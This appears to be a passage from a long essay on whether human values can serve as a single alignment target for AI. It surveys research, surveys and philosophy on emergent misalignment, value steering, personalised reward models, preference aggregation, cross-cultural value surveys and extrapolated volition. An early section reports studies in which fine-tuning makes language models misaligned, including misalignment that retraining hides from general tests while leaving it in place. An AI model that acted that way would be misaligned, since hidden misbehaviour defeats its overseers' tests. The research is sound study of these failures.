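Studies of models' internal features also suggest that characters are involved in emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned,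 but training on questions and answers based on them did. This may be because a model has to be trained to speak as a villain, not just on text about one.

Woodruff's result has another possible explanation. One reader suggested that the model had become inclined to give unpopular answers, which include evil ones. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to test the model on opinions that are unpopular but good.

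*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the main challenge to both explanations. It measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal space. After fine-tuning, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were only instructed to be evil did not show this pattern consistently, which suggests that fine-tuning does not just switch a model to an evil character. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's internal states before fine-tuning predict how misaligned its answers will be afterwards.

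Li and colleagues also found that the misalignment direction is less general than it had seemed. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In one model, the direction from bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 with the direction from risky financial advice, but −0.04 with the one from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. If there were a single direction for bad conduct, the rate should have fallen.

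It is also unclear how lasting the change is. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparently instant recovery depended largely on the length of the replies in the training data. *Knowingly Wrong* cites evidence that retraining on harmless data can hide the misalignment from general tests while leaving it in place for prompts that resemble the original training.

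The evidence fits a learned character better than a single feature for bad conduct, provided that the character doesn't switch on or off as a whole. Models seem to have learned which traits go together in human writing, and fine-tuning on one trait strengthens the others, most of all in situations like those in the training data. This resembles one of Boyd's property clusters, held together partly by the habits of storytellers. Such a cluster could easily include things that nobody should count as wrong. Someone who likes out-of-tune recorders demands nothing of other people, but the models apparently don't keep such tastes separate from cruelty.

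### Directions for particular values

Other researchers have looked for directions that correspond to specific values, which mainly tests whether a model represents those values. They use psychologist Shalom Schwartz's arrangement of basic values in a circle. Compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), are close together, while conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, are far apart. If a model had learned each value separately, its directions would have no reason to form a circle.

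Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, extracted directions for 20 values from several open models. On a circle of 20 values, each step is 18°, so the theory predicts a similarity of cos(18° × *k*) between the directions for values *k* steps apart. This is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. With the best method, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured similarities was 0.51 in Qwen3.5-9B, so the circle is present but accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. Larger models in the same family fitted the circle better, while training to follow instructions reduced the best correlation to 0.33.

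Some methods choose a direction only by how well it makes a model give the desired answers. These directions changed the answers about as well as the others did, but their arrangement had almost no relation to Schwartz's circle. Steering can therefore make a model express benevolence without using anything like a concept of benevolence. When the directions did fit the circle, pushing a model towards one value also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones.

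The directions also carry over between languages to some extent. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, extracted directions for ten values from English conversations and tested them on translated versions of Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale. Adding a direction raised the score for its value by an average of 1.9 points in English, 1.4 in Chinese, 2.1 in Spanish and 1.3 in Korean. In a separate test of behaviour, the direction for power increased power-seeking and the one for benevolence reduced it. The directions therefore affect what the model does, but these results don't show which values it acts on when nobody intervenes.

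Both groups chose the values in advance and then looked for them. Their results show that a model can distinguish Schwartz's values, but not that it would have divided human motives this way by itself. People also write often about kindness, ambition and tradition, so a model trained on their writing could learn how these are related even if the relations exist only in human habits of thought and speech.

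### Do different models form the same concepts?

Wentworth's claim was about a wide range of predictors, so it also matters whether different models come to represent things in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations become more alike and approach a shared statistical picture of the world, even if one model learns from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus about what the models are converging on.

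Part of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when those networks are no more alike. When they corrected for this, most of the overall similarity disappeared. The models still placed the same items close together, but the distances between items differed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove the overall similarity because of how it handles the choice of layers. They consider the question open.

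*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained networks with random settings were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on one common measure. It concludes that the similarity comes partly from a shared design, and that models agree more about how to represent their input than about how to reason from it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that the evidence shows only that models develop similar useful structures, which need not be the structure of reality.

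That objection matters less for human values than for physics. An engineer who wants a system to understand Maria needs it to have a usable concept of what she cares about, whether or not that concept reflects anything deeper. The disagreement about distances is more worrying. Two models could both place lying close to cheating and still differ on how much worse cheating is. Most of these comparisons use general images and text, so they don't show that concepts of value converge to the same degree.

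There is some evidence of agreement about evaluation in particular. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) found that the direction from negative to positive is largely the same in English, Polish and French, most clearly in English and Polish. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that the brain activity of native speakers of three languages follows shared conceptual features, which language models help to predict. One suggested reason is that people everywhere deal with similar things, such as parents. Since all these models learned from human language, we can't infer from their agreement whether a system that learned about people in some other way would form the same concepts.

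### Whose values the models represent

People who call human values a natural category may be making any of four claims. These experiments bear mainly on the third, that any good predictor of human behaviour will form a concept of what humans value. They support a modest version of this claim, that models trained on human writing represent many values, and some of the relations between them, in ways that partly carry over to new languages. They provide little evidence about whether valuing is one kind of mental state in people, or about what people would value after reflection.

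The experiments also do not show that people value the same things. Schwartz's circle describes which values go together, not which matter most. Someone who puts tradition first and someone who puts independence first can agree that the two often conflict, so a model could reproduce the circle perfectly without favouring either value. Similarly, people can recognise the same villain without sharing all their values, since those who disagree about abortion or taxes can usually agree that it is wrong to poison a guest.

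When a study gives each action or answer a single score, that score reflects the judgment of the people or model that assigned it. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the scores came from a few Americans. In much of the work on emergent misalignment, another language model rates how evil each answer is. Li and colleagues found that such ratings correlated at only about 0.6 with a human annotator's.

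Asking a model a moral question in Hindi may produce an answer further from what Hindi speakers think than asking it in English. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models on moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' judgments differed substantially between languages, although the structure of their reasoning was similar. They generally matched human judgments best in English, even when those judgments came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of each language.

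## Do different tastes in food rule out a single target?

Dogs differ greatly in size and coat but are still dogs. Similarly, if Maria eats vanilla and Tom eats pistachio, that alone is no reason to deny that human tastes form a natural category.

An alignment target has to rank outcomes, because a system that acts on it must bring about one outcome and not another. A category only separates members from non-members. If a customer asks a breeder for "a dog", the breeder may know everything about dogs and still not know whether to bring a greyhound or a pug. Bringing the most typical dog won't help a customer who needs one to herd sheep. Similarly, a system could have an excellent concept of what humans like to eat and still be unable to choose what to serve.

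### One rule, different lunches

"Serve vanilla" pleases Maria and disappoints Tom, but "serve each person what that person likes" pleases them both. A doctor who sets doses by body weight follows one rule, although a child and an adult get different amounts, and this rule about food works the same way. We can write it as a single function over outcomes. Let *xᵢ* be what person *i* gets, which we can call their share, and let *uᵢ* be how much they value it. Then

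U(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Suppose Maria values vanilla at 6 and pistachio at 1, while Tom values vanilla at 3 and pistachio at 8. A function that adds their values gives 9 if both get vanilla, 9 if both get pistachio, and 14 if each gets their favourite. This function ranks every possible outcome and treats their different tastes as facts about them.

In this example, it doesn't matter whether Tom's numbers are on the same scale as Maria's. If we multiplied all of his by ten, the best outcome would still be vanilla for her and pistachio for him, because her getting vanilla doesn't stop him from getting pistachio.

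Developers can build reward models that take the person as an input in this way. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites several methods that describe each user's rewards with factors that all users share and coefficients that belong to one user. For ice cream, the shared factors might be sweetness and nuttiness:

uᵢ(flavour) = aᵢ × sweetness + bᵢ × nuttiness.

If vanilla scores 3 for sweetness and 0 for nuttiness, and pistachio scores 2 and 3, then coefficients of 2 and −1 give Maria's values above, and coefficients of 1 and 2 give Tom's. The system can use the same flavour scores for everyone, so it needs to learn only two numbers about a new customer.

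*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for giving up the single shared reward signal. If one user wants formal answers, another casual ones and a third technical ones, a single signal loses these differences. According to the paper, the best systems will likely put a user's immediate context in the prompt and learn stable, long-term preferences through training.

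Learning individual preferences is still difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models could identify what particular users prefer, and the best one, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain. Larger models were not reliably better. One 20-billion-parameter model scored lower in every domain than a 7-billion-parameter version. These difficulties in estimating each *uᵢ* don't show that the target is badly defined.

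### Can two people disagree about what is tasty and both be right?

If Maria says that sardines are tasty and Tom says they aren't, they seem to contradict each other, which they don't do by merely ordering different flavours. In *Faultless Disagreement*, the philosopher Max Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. He says most people think this happens, but a short argument seems to rule it out. If sardines are tasty, Tom believes something untrue, and if they aren't, Maria does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

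A realist accepts this argument and concludes that either Maria or Tom is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that unapologetic realism ignores an obvious difference between topics. When two people disagree about how many people are in a room, they assume that someone has miscounted, but when they disagree about whether sardines taste good, they don't assume that either of them has made a mistake.

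On another view, Maria means only that she likes sardines and Tom means only that he doesn't, so they aren't disagreeing. Kölbel thinks this view loses a distinction people need. Suppose he believes on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, then changes his mind after looking at more paintings. He may want to say that his earlier opinion was false, although it was true that he preferred Matisse at the time.

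Kölbel's solution is that truth is relative to a perspective. "Chocolate ice cream is delicious" can be true in Maria's perspective and false in Tom's, and a person is mistaken only if they believe something that is false in their own perspective. By contrast, the rules of belief don't allow conflicting answers about the number of chairs in a room to both be correct.

Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, argues that relativism doesn't solve the problem. If Maria judges Tom's belief from her own perspective, it is false, so she has to regard him as mistaken. If she judges it from his perspective, it is true, but then they no longer disagree, just as someone in New York who says the weather is hot doesn't disagree with someone in Scotland who says it is cool. According to Wright, most theorists now reject faultless disagreement as incoherent, though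 he thinks a different theory of truth can make it coherent. *The nature of disagreement* (2021) instead treats these cases as a kind of incompatibility between preferences.

A system that serves lunch doesn't need to settle this dispute. The sum depends on how much Maria and Tom value what they eat, and a realist who is certain that Tom is wrong about sardines can still agree that he would rather have pizza. The dispute would matter if the system aimed to make people eat whatever is really tasty, whether or not they like it, but hardly anyone wants that.

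Kölbel also points out that some disagreements about taste do involve a mistake, and these matter more for the target. Tom may dislike sardines only because the one tin he tried had gone off. Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. A system that learned from Tom's past orders would keep sardines away from him and never find out that he likes them fresh. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one user's feedback may similarly overfit to their past judgments and make their preferences more extreme.

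### Pizza, seafood and tasty food

In *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, imagines one person who loves pizza and hates seafood, and another with the opposite tastes. They disagree about dishes, but both want tasty food. Ruthenis hypothesizes that at a high enough level of abstraction, most people's preferences merge into a preference for one thing, such as human flourishing.

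Ruthenis thinks a counting argument slightly supports this. An abstract description distinguishes fewer states than a detailed one. For example, a person has fewer possible moods than their brain has possible arrangements of atoms. Some conflicting preferences about the details must therefore become the same preference at the abstract level. This is true, but it makes agreement less impressive. There are 720 ways to rank six states without ties and only two ways to rank two, so two people who each ranked two abstract states by tossing a coin would agree half the time.

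Charlie Steiner, who wrote the short post about there being too many natural abstractions, objected that people may agree on a label without agreeing on what it covers. Suppose we describe the world only as "good" or "bad", and allow only the actions "stay" and "swap". Nearly everyone will agree to swap a bad world for a good one, but if they disagree about which real situations are good, they will still disagree about what to do. Similarly, "good food" means pizza to one person and fish to another.

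Ruthenis replied that "good" and "bad" are not objective states of a system, whereas natural abstractions are objective features of it. For example, a vast number of particles might turn out to form two bodies in orbit around each other, and this would be true whatever the observer cared about. The pizza lover and the seafood lover can also both recognise the idea of food that tastes good to whoever eats it. Steiner agreed, but said that this idea is only about their values, is no longer an abstraction of them, and doesn't guide real actions in the way that a person's own values do.

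Steiner seems to be right about this. Nobody can cook dinner using only the idea of food that tastes good to its eater, because that abstraction leaves out what each eater likes. Someone who loves pizza also may not care whether anyone else enjoys their dinner, so a rule that counts everyone's enjoyment may not summarise what she wants. But she could still accept the rule as fair, and a shared target may not need more than that.

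Ruthenis then offered a model with six detailed states. The abstract state *x* covers *a*, *b* and *c*, and *y* covers *d*, *e* and *f*. Ruthenis specified only how two people, A and B, rank the states, so the numbers here are an illustration. Suppose A and B have to share a dinner, which might be satay (*a*), pizza (*b*) or fish (*c*). The other three states are different ways they could end up with no dinner.

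| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value to B | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If someone picks one of the three dinners at random, A and B can each expect (10 + 8 + 6)/3 = 8, so both prefer *x* to *y*. Ruthenis argues that once they have agreed on *x*, they can let chance pick the dinner and don't have to compare dishes.

Suppose B has a severe peanut allergy and values the satay at −50. B's average falls to (−50 + 8 + 10)/3, or about −10.7. B would now rather have no dinner than take part in the draw, so A and B no longer agree on *x*, even though A's values and B's values for pizza and fish haven't changed. Any value below −18 for the satay would have this effect.

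Ruthenis also notes that the detailed states within an abstract one needn't be equally likely. If pizza and fish were equally likely and satay came up less than about 15% of the time, B would still gain on average from the draw, though most people with an allergy would want better odds. Pizza would still give both A and B a value of 8, but they would have to go back to comparing dishes to discover this, as Steiner had said they would.

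In the same discussion, one participant applied the model to a human and a flatworm. State *a* is the human's ideal world, *b* is the world as it is, and *c* is the flatworm's ideal. The human wouldn't stop improving the world to please a flatworm, and wouldn't be happy enough in the flatworm's utopia. The reply was that the model leaves out a better bargain, in which the cubic mile around the flatworm stays as it is and the human gets everything else. More generally, everyone could have a safe garden of their own. This arrangement has the same form as the sum of separate shares, and people would only have to live with knowing that other people's gardens exist.

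### When one person's lunch affects another's

Separate gardens are possible only if there is enough for everyone. Suppose the ice cream van can bring only one tub to a party. Giving everyone vanilla and giving everyone pistachio both score 9, so it now matters whether Maria's numbers and Tom's are on the same scale. If hers should be twice as large, vanilla wins by 15 to 10.

We can't work out the right scale from their choices alone. One commenter on Ruthenis's post illustrates this with a game in which neither player cares what the other wants. Either you get ice cream and I get stabbed, or neither happens. As a pattern of preferences, this is the same as two people wanting different flavours from a single tub. We can tell the cases apart only because we know how much worse a stabbing is than missing a dessert. So wherever people's shares compete, the target needs some rule for weighing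 one person against another.

Shares can also overlap. If Maria finds the smell of raw fish disgusting, Tom's sushi at the next desk makes her lunch worse. Economists call such a side effect an externality. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes social alignment as making AI systems take account of such harm to other people, as well as the benefits to the systems' operators. The sum can account for the harm to Maria if her share includes the air around her desk.

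Ruthenis also mentions a person who hates seafood so much that just knowing it exists offends them, so keeping the smell away won't satisfy them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed preferences of this kind in *The DeFunis Case*, an essay in The New York Review of Books (1976). A *personal preference* is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, while an *external preference* is about what other people get. In the formula, the utility of a person with an external preference depends on everyone's shares, not just their own.

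If the sum includes external preferences, it can justify harming minorities. Suppose Tom values fish at 10 and pizza at 4, and each person who is offended by his eating fish loses 0.1. Once more than 60 people are offended, the total is higher if Tom eats pizza. Chang describes a more serious version by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds even the presence of a small minority disagreeable, and removing the minority could be right by a utilitarian calculation. The philosopher R. M. Hare answered that no real hatred is strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. But as Chang points out, the hatred needn't be very strong if enough people feel it.

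Dworkin's solution was to leave external preferences out. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. If it counts the preferences of people who don't swim but admire athletes, swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own. If it counts the preferences of people who consider theatre immoral, actors and audiences lose out because others disapprove of what they enjoy. Either way, a person's chance of getting what they want depends on how much others respect them or their way of life.

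The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring people's external preferences is a kind of undercounting, which denies those people equal concern. Chang agrees that Dworkin's complaint about double counting assumes what it is meant to prove. Harsanyi gives a better reason for excluding malicious preferences. If we add up preferences out of goodwill towards everyone, goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another.

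That reason doesn't apply so easily to love. Maria's wish that her son eat well is an external preference, and an assistant that ignored it while doing her shopping would serve her badly. It seems reasonable for the assistant to follow that wish when she spends her own money, but not for a school canteen to give her son a larger portion because she loves him more than other mothers love their children. *Aligned with Whom?* warns that an altruist who is wrong about what other people prefer becomes a dictator, so even at home the assistant would have to learn what the boy likes.

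The two kinds of preference can also be impossible to separate. Dworkin's example is a white student who wants only white classmates. This preference concerns the student's own company, but it often comes from contempt for black people. A system that learned from the student's choices would have no reliable way to determine how much of the preference to discard. Dworkin thought rights could help, because a right to choose for oneself protects people from a majority's external preferences even when nobody can filter them out. But Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that it may be hard to guarantee that a system respects rights if it learns and decides mainly by optimising a function.

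Leaving out external preferences can also produce an outcome that everyone likes less than an alternative. The economist Amartya Sen, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), thinks society should let you have pink walls even if most people would prefer them white. But he also describes a prude and a lewd man with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. If only personal preferences count, the lewd man should read it, because he wants to and the prude doesn't. But the prude would rather read it himself than have the lewd man enjoy it, and the lewd man would rather make the prude uncomfortable than read it himself. Both therefore prefer that the prude reads the book.

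The philosopher Allan Gibbard's answer was to let people trade their rights. The lewd man starts with the right to read the book, and he and the prude can agree that the prude will read it instead. Sen objected that nobody could easily check that the prude really read it, and that people who believe in minding their own business might refuse the deal. Chang replies that anyone who refuses doesn't prefer the swap, all things considered. Gibbard's approach works well for a person-relative target. The system could treat each person's share as theirs to control, then let people bargain over it.

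### A sandwich for someone who thinks meat is wrong

Suppose Anna thinks it is wrong to eat meat but would enjoy the flavour of ham more than that of cheese. If "what that person likes" refers only to flavour, the system should give her ham. Dworkin's theory suggests the same, because he would leave out even preferences about one's own consumption if they depend on moral or political views. Chang objects that a planner who followed this theory would treat people's convictions as distortions to correct, and would try to get environmentalists to recycle less. Chang would instead count moral convictions that concern a person's own life. On his view, the system should give Anna cheese and keep pork out of Maria's lunch.

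Anna also thinks that Tom shouldn't eat ham. Under Chang's rule, this is an external preference, so the system should ignore it and serve Tom his ham. The rule seems fair when the person complaining is offended by seafood, since that person wants Tom to give up a meal to spare their feelings. But Anna objects because of what happened to the pig, not to protect her own feelings. She wouldn't be satisfied if the system hid Tom's sandwich or gave her a pill that stopped her minding.

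The formula adds up values for people and has no term for the pig. If it had one, the system would have to weigh Tom's enjoyment of ham against the pig's life. Anna and Tom disagree about whether the pig should have a term, so the formula can't be neutral between them. A limit on harm has the same problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a rule, based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people may use AI as they wish as long as they don't use it to harm others. Anna and Tom could both accept this rule and still disagree about whether a pig is one of the "others".

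Counting how many people agree with Anna wouldn't settle the matter either. Replying to letters in The New York Review of Books later in 1976, Dworkin explained that external preferences are not bad in themselves, and that nobody could be a liberal without having some. He argued that a welfare programme is right or wrong on its merits, however popular it is. By the same reasoning, Anna's case has to rest on what pigs are like and what people owe them, and the designers of a target have to decide on those grounds whether to include pigs.

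Showing that the disagreement about meat is faultless wouldn't help the person-relative target. Kölbel lists moral value among the subjects where faultless disagreement might be possible, but even if neither Anna nor Tom has made a mistake, she still wants him to stop eating ham. The target runs into trouble when a preference extends beyond the person's own eating. Someone who can't bear the existence of seafood needn't think that people who eat it are mistaken, but the target can't satisfy that person without taking away Tom's fish. Maria takes her religion's rule about pork very seriously, but the target can satisfy her completely as long as she applies the rule only to herself.

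## How far do people's values differ, and would reflection bring them together?

A shared target can give Maria vanilla and Tom pistachio, but it can't satisfy both Tom, who wants to eat ham, and Anna, who wants him to stop. How much this matters depends on how often people's values conflict like this, and on whether they would still conflict if people knew more and thought for longer. Psychologists have surveyed people's present values in much of the world, but the debate about what people would value after a thousand years of reflection relies on argument, because nobody can survey those values.

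### Ten values in a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose circle of values researchers have looked for inside language models, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives, so a liking for vanilla is too specific to count. He reasoned that people everywhere have biological needs, have to coordinate with one another and depend on their group's survival, and he derived ten types of value from these requirements. The table lists them in order of their average importance across 13 nations, as reported in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001).

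| Rank | Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| 2–3 | Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself |
| 2–3 | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |
| 4 | Security | Safety and stability |
| 5 | Conformity | Keeping to rules and not upsetting others |
| 6 | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| 7 | Hedonism | Pleasure |
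| 8 | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty |
| 9 | Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion |
| 10 | Power | Status, wealth and control over others |

If Tom leaves the family firm to start a band, he gains self-direction and stimulation but gives up some security and tradition, which are on the other side of Schwartz's circle of values. *The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (2018) explains that the circle has two main dimensions. Benevolence and universalism are opposite power and achievement, while self-direction and stimulation are opposite conformity, security and tradition. Hedonism falls between stimulation and achievement. Studies in more than 70 countries have found roughly this arrangement.

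To check whether his list of ten value types left anything out, Schwartz invited researchers in 18 countries to add values that mattered in their own culture. Each added value correlated with one of the ten types. According to the European Social Survey (2023), the ten types probably cover all the major value orientations that cultures recognise.

### What nations agree on

In Schwartz's original survey, people rate 56 or 57 items, such as honesty, wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi averaged the ratings for each type of value and adjusted for people in some countries rating everything higher. Their data covered adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54.

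They then compared each nation's ten averages with those of all the other nations. The mean correlation was 0.92 among the 13 nations, with a low of 0.80 for Chile and a high of 0.97 for white South Africans. The mean was 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Benevolence ranked first and power last in all three sets of averages.

The main exceptions were black African teachers and students, who put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Their correlations with the worldwide averages were only 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. But the African samples correlated closely with one another (0.92 and 0.94), so they seem to share a different ranking, not just give noisier answers. Students in Fiji and the Philippines ranked values in a similar way.

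Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the usual ranking of values reflects what societies need. A group can't survive without cooperation among people who live closely together, so parents teach benevolence early and often. It also needs people who will work and solve problems, and it has to leave them some room to enjoy themselves. Concern for outsiders ranks below benevolence because people need less of it when they deal mostly with their own group.

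If this explanation is right, some of the values people agree on lead them to want different things. Maria and another mother each put their own child's welfare first. Both would score high on benevolence, but they could still compete for the last place at a good school.

### Differences between neighbours

National averages can also hide disagreement within countries. Suppose half the people in each of two countries rate tradition at 6 and self-direction at 2, while the other half do the reverse. Both values average 4 in each country, so the countries look identical even though the two halves of each population have opposite priorities.

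Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked at individuals as well as countries. They used three surveys that measure values differently: Schwartz's survey of students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), a shorter questionnaire in 19 European countries (42,359) and the World Values Survey in 62 countries (84,887). They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and they think this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity varied as one would expect of a value shared within each culture.

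*Differences in work values* (2014) estimates that about 85% of the variation in these values is between people in the same country. That would make the typical difference between two people from the same country √0.85, or about 92%, of the typical difference between two people from different countries. Giving each country its own AI system, aligned with its average values, would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

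The 85% figure for variation within countries is probably somewhat too high, because careless answers look like differences between individuals. Suppose real differences between countries contribute 2 units of variance and real differences within them contribute 8, so that 80% of the real variance lies within countries. If careless answers add another 5 units within countries, that share appears to be 13/15, or about 87%.

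The share also depends heavily on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) analysed 243 questions from the World Values Survey. Across the 59 countries in the main analysis, a person's country accounted for 31% of the variation in answers about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 9% for science and technology. Even on sexuality, more than two thirds of the variation was between people in the same country. People nearly everywhere considered family important.

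Countries have also moved further apart on some of these subjects. Between the first and most recent World Values Survey results for each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Between 1981 and 2022, the 76 countries with repeated surveys diverged most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom, such as whether homosexuality and divorce are justifiable.

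### Do abstract questions create agreement?

Nearly everyone can endorse "honesty" and still disagree about whether to tell a dying man that his wife was unfaithful. So the consensus on such values could come partly from how little the words specify.

Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that rating abstract values out of context is unsuitable for some of the world's population. In six of their samples, the answers did not distinguish all ten values. To test whether the ranking depended on their choice of items, they also split the items at random into two halves 20 times. The halves gave similar rankings, with a mean correlation of 0.82. This test addresses the concern about item choice but not abstraction, since the items in both halves are abstract.

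A less abstract questionnaire is a better test. Schwartz, Melech and colleagues tried one in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, using representative samples in South Africa and Italy and a sample of 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. The values were related to one another much as the theory predicts, which supports the circular arrangement of the values but not the ranking of their importance. However, among 200 Israeli students, the average importance of the ten values on the new and very different questionnaire correlated at 0.95 with the averages from the original survey.

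People's ratings also predict some of what they do, including how they vote and which medical specialty they choose, so the ratings are not just lip service. People therefore probably agree to a considerable extent about which broad goals matter most. The larger national differences on sexuality and religion suggest that this agreement does little to settle specific questions. But those subjects may simply be more divisive, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from asking about something more specific.

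### Wanting what one would want

Some disagreements come from ignorance. Tom dislikes sardines because the only tin he tried had gone off, and he might eat less ham if he knew more about pigs. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as a target that would take such ignorance into account. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that cohere, meaning those that the extrapolated people share or that at least do not conflict.

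Suppose the system extrapolates Anna's and Tom's values. If both come to think that eating pigs is wrong, it can help end the practice. If both come to think it is harmless, Anna's objection disappears. If they still disagree, they leave the system no coherent wish to act on. In the LessWrong discussion of a later essay by Joe Carlsmith, one reader recalled that Yudkowsky's design checks whether human values cohere and shuts itself down if they don't. The proposal therefore doesn't assume people will converge, but it is of little use unless they converge on enough to guide action.

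It does assume that each person's reflection has a definite result. If Tom would become a vegetarian after reading the philosophers in one order and a committed meat-eater after reading them in another, someone has to choose the order. It also assumes that people should accept the result. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research group Forethought, gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would no longer give your partner's interests any special weight. You might still not want to spend the money as that version of you would.

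Yudkowsky seems to have been fairly optimistic that human values would converge. He wrote that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with other people if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about them. He would reserve the claim that two parties are just "different optimization processes", with nothing to argue about, for things like a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI system that wants only to make paperclips. Readers disagree about how much convergence he expected. One thought he meant only that reflection would lead humans to a region that is small compared with the space of all possible goals. People in that region could still dislike one another's ideal worlds.

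Some researchers would now replace extrapolated volition with a less ambitious target. But anyone who plans to let a very powerful system act on one set of values has to consider how much people would lose if those values were slightly wrong for them.

### How fragile is value?

Yudkowsky thinks that losing one part of what we value can make the rest worthless. Carlsmith (2024) collects his examples in *An even deeper atheism*. If people lost the capacity for boredom, they might spend eternity replaying one perfect experience. If they stopped caring about contact with reality, they might live in machines that fed them pleasant illusions. If the future contained no consciousness, a civilisation could appear to flourish with nobody there to enjoy it.

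As Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, points out, these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. A simple model shows why that matters. Suppose a planner divides one unit of resources between pleasure, *p*, and contact with reality, *r*, and the value of the result to Maria is

U = p × r.

Maria does best with an even split between pleasure and reality, which gives her 0.25. A planner who cares only about pleasure puts nothing into reality, so Maria gets zero. A planner who cares about both and puts 60% into pleasure gives her 0.24, or 96% of the best possible result. In this model, getting the weights slightly wrong does far less harm than leaving a value out.

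The result also depends on how the goods combine. If Maria's value were √p + √r, the planner who ignored reality would still give her 1 out of a maximum of about 1.41, or 71% of the possible value. So the fragility premise requires both that people value several things and that having plenty of one can't make up for lacking another.

Yudkowsky also thinks the point holds more widely, and that even small changes to an exact definition of happiness would quickly destroy the value of a future built on it. Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this is *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law (the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it). Two ways of scoring outcomes may agree closely on familiar outcomes but not across the much larger set that a powerful optimiser searches. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong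 measure may then be no better, by the right measure, than one picked at random.

The argument depends on the agreement between the two measures breaking down. Suppose both follow a bell curve and their correlation stays at 0.9 however far one searches. Out of a million options, the one that does best on the wrong measure will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on that measure, and on average about 4.4 above on the right one. The optimiser would get 90% of the possible improvement despite using the wrong measure. Carlsmith grants that the argument isn't airtight and that someone needs to say much more about when and why the correlation fails.

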